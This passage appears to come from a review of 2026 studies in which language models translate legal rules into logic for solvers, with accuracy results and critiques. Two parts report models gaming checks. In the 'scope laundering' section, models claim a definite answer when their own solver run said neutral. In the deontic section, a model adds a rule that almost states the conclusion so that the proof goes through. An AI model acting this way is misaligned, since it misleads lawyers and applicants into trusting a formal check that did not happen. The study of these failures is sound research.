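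In its developers' evaluation, L4L achieved an F1 of 0.75 for identifying the specific offence provisions, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o alone. For general provisions, such as those on the offender's age, L4L scored 0.35 and the best model alone scored 0.24. Most of the improvement came from naming fewer irrelevant provisions, as one would hope from a consistency check.

The sentencing results are less clear. L4L's predictions were off by 17.3 months on average, slightly worse than the 16.0 months for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. L4L did better than any single model only when the researchers supplied the correct statutes, with an error of 12.1 months against 14.9 for the next best. Without the Z3 solver, the error rose to 25.3 months, but all three scores for that version are identical to those of a GPT model with document retrieval, so that version may have lacked more than the solver. When the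 researchers altered facts in the case descriptions, L4L identified 56% of the provisions affected, about the same as DeepSeek V3 alone, so the solver did not make up for facts that the models had missed.

LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), looks up formulas in an existing legal knowledge base and matches each fact to an element such as conduct, mental state or causation, so it doesn't have to translate the statute again for each case. When it finds a conflict, it can still revise either the facts or the rules.

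### Do models translate legal text faithfully?

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested autoformalisation on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task is to decide whether a clause P entails a statement H, contradicts it or leaves it open. H is entailed if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, and contradicted if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable. Otherwise the answer is "neutral".

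The researchers started from an existing dataset whose labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation. When they relabelled 400 examples by the strict definition, 109 labels changed, 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral". For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes the agreement doesn't mention, one must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. The two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels and mostly disagreed about whether a clause was enough to support a statement, so even people are unsure how much a faithful translation may assume.

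Five models then did the task in three ways. In the first, they answered directly. In the second, they translated the text into first-order logic and classified it themselves, with an instruction to run the solver. In the third, Z3 classified the text from the same kind of translation. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over its translation | Z3 reasons over the translation |
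|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Using Z3 was more accurate than answering directly only for Claude. Claude's lead with Z3 may be larger than the table suggests, because the study's breakdown of its errors with Z3 adds up to 12%, not 25.5%. For the other models, between 6% and 29% of the Z3 programs were still unusable after three rounds of repair, but this does not explain the whole deficit. Even without the unusable programs, Z3 would have been right in about 59% of cases for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS and 57% for Qwen, which is less often than when these models answered directly.

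Models answering directly often called a statement entailed when the clause left it open. The Z3 solver more often returned "neutral" for a statement that did follow, because the translation had left out an assumption. Either mistake could harm a party relying on the contract, but only the first involves an obligation that isn't in the contract.

Translations can also add terms that aren't in the contract. When a model translated a clause requiring the parties to return all materials on request, its formulas included extra permissions and "survival" clauses. Z3 may then draw conclusions that follow from the formulas but not from the contract itself.

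The middle column of the table has the highest score for three of the five models, but in those answers the models often labelled a statement as entailed or contradicted when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen if invalid inputs are left out. A lawyer who received such an answer would believe that a formal check had taken place.

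The researchers suggest having a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, then asking a lawyer whether those assumptions hold. For the clause above, the question would be whether the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. This is a sensible way to handle "neutral" answers because it gives a person a precise question to decide, but the researchers leave it to future work.

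### Does a deontic logic help?

First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so "you must submit the assignment" does not imply "you may submit it" unless someone adds an axiom. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) compared first-order logic with three deontic logics. In KD, the standard deontic logic, axiom D supplies this inference. The second is a dyadic logic that ranks situations, and the third, by Carmo and Jones, separates ideal from actual obligations.

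The 103 test problems include 47 with reasoning patterns typical of bioethics, but no legal cases. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1 translates a premise, an explanation and a conclusion into one of the logics, and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

GPT-4o did best with KD, producing a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 problems. KD also needed the fewest revisions. Both models struggled with first-order logic overall, although it caused fewer syntax errors and worked best for commonsense reasoning.

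KD's success is surprising because the logic turns Chisholm's puzzle into a contradiction. But a high success rate is not evidence that the logic represents the original norms more faithfully. The rate measures whether the prover can complete a proof, and the model can change the explanation until it does. In one problem, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. GPT-4o's first revision under KD added a rule that one ought to treat when the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. This new norm is very nearly the desired conclusion. Many doctors would accept it, but in a legal case the model would have supplied a rule that no legislature had passed.

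### Checking an agency's explanation

A solver can also check the reasons an authority gives for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends benefits, it must send the applicant a notice with the legal basis for the decision. OpenAI's o1 model translates the regulations and the notice's reasoning into formulas, and the facts come from published appeal decisions. An SMT solver then checks whether the rules, reasoning, facts and outcome are consistent.

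One rule reads

gross income > limit for household size → ¬eligible

In the worked example, a person living alone had a monthly income of $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082, and the county ended the benefits. The solver found no inconsistency. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept everything else the same, the solver reported a conflict with the income regulation.

They repeated this for 50 cases, testing each with its original outcome and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer in 98 of the 100 tests. Identifying the regulation responsible for a conflict was harder, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

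Reversing the outcome is an easy test because it produces a notice that contradicts itself. More realistic errors would be an outdated income limit or the wrong household size. The reversed example also tests for a wrongful approval, but applicants need protection against wrongful refusals. The example rule cannot detect these on its own because it only determines when somebody is ineligible. If the county had ended the benefits of a person with an income of $1,000, the rule would not apply, and the solver would find no inconsistency unless another encoded rule made that person eligible.

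Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla caution that a conflict shows only that the notice does not justify the decision under the encoded rules, and that the decision itself may still be right.

### What does the solver certify?

Of these studies, L4L and *Know Your Limits* most directly compare models alone with models that use a solver. L4L found modest gains in identifying provisions, and *Know Your Limits* found a gain for one of five models. Boven and colleagues did not ask their models directly for a verdict, so their results do not show whether the Catala program improved the verdict, apart from correcting Mistral's mistake about the dates.

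Giving a model more time to reason is an unreliable alternative. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) tested models on deciding whether to prosecute. GPT-5.4's average F1 over the two outcomes fell from 0.77 without extended reasoning to 0.45 at the highest reasoning setting. Moderate reasoning did help some other models on a more detailed version of the task.

Lee makes the strongest claim for solvers, and has designed, but not yet built, a system for calculating drink-driving fines in South Korea. A language model extracts the blood alcohol level and other sentencing factors from police files, quoting the passage that supports each one. A prosecutor must approve every factor before it reaches the Z3 solver. For a first-time offender with a level of 0.12% and no special factors, the recommended fine is 5 to 8 million won. If the prosecutor also approves "high risk to public traffic safety"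 because the driver hit a median barrier, the case moves into the aggravated range.

Lee describes the resulting range as "guaranteed to be free of hallucination". The guarantee covers only the calculation. Z3 proves that the range follows from the encoded guidelines and the approved facts, but not that the programmer encoded the guidelines correctly or that the model read the police file correctly. Z3 also cannot determine whether hitting a barrier makes the driving "high risk", an open-textured question that an overworked prosecutor answers in this design by ticking a box.
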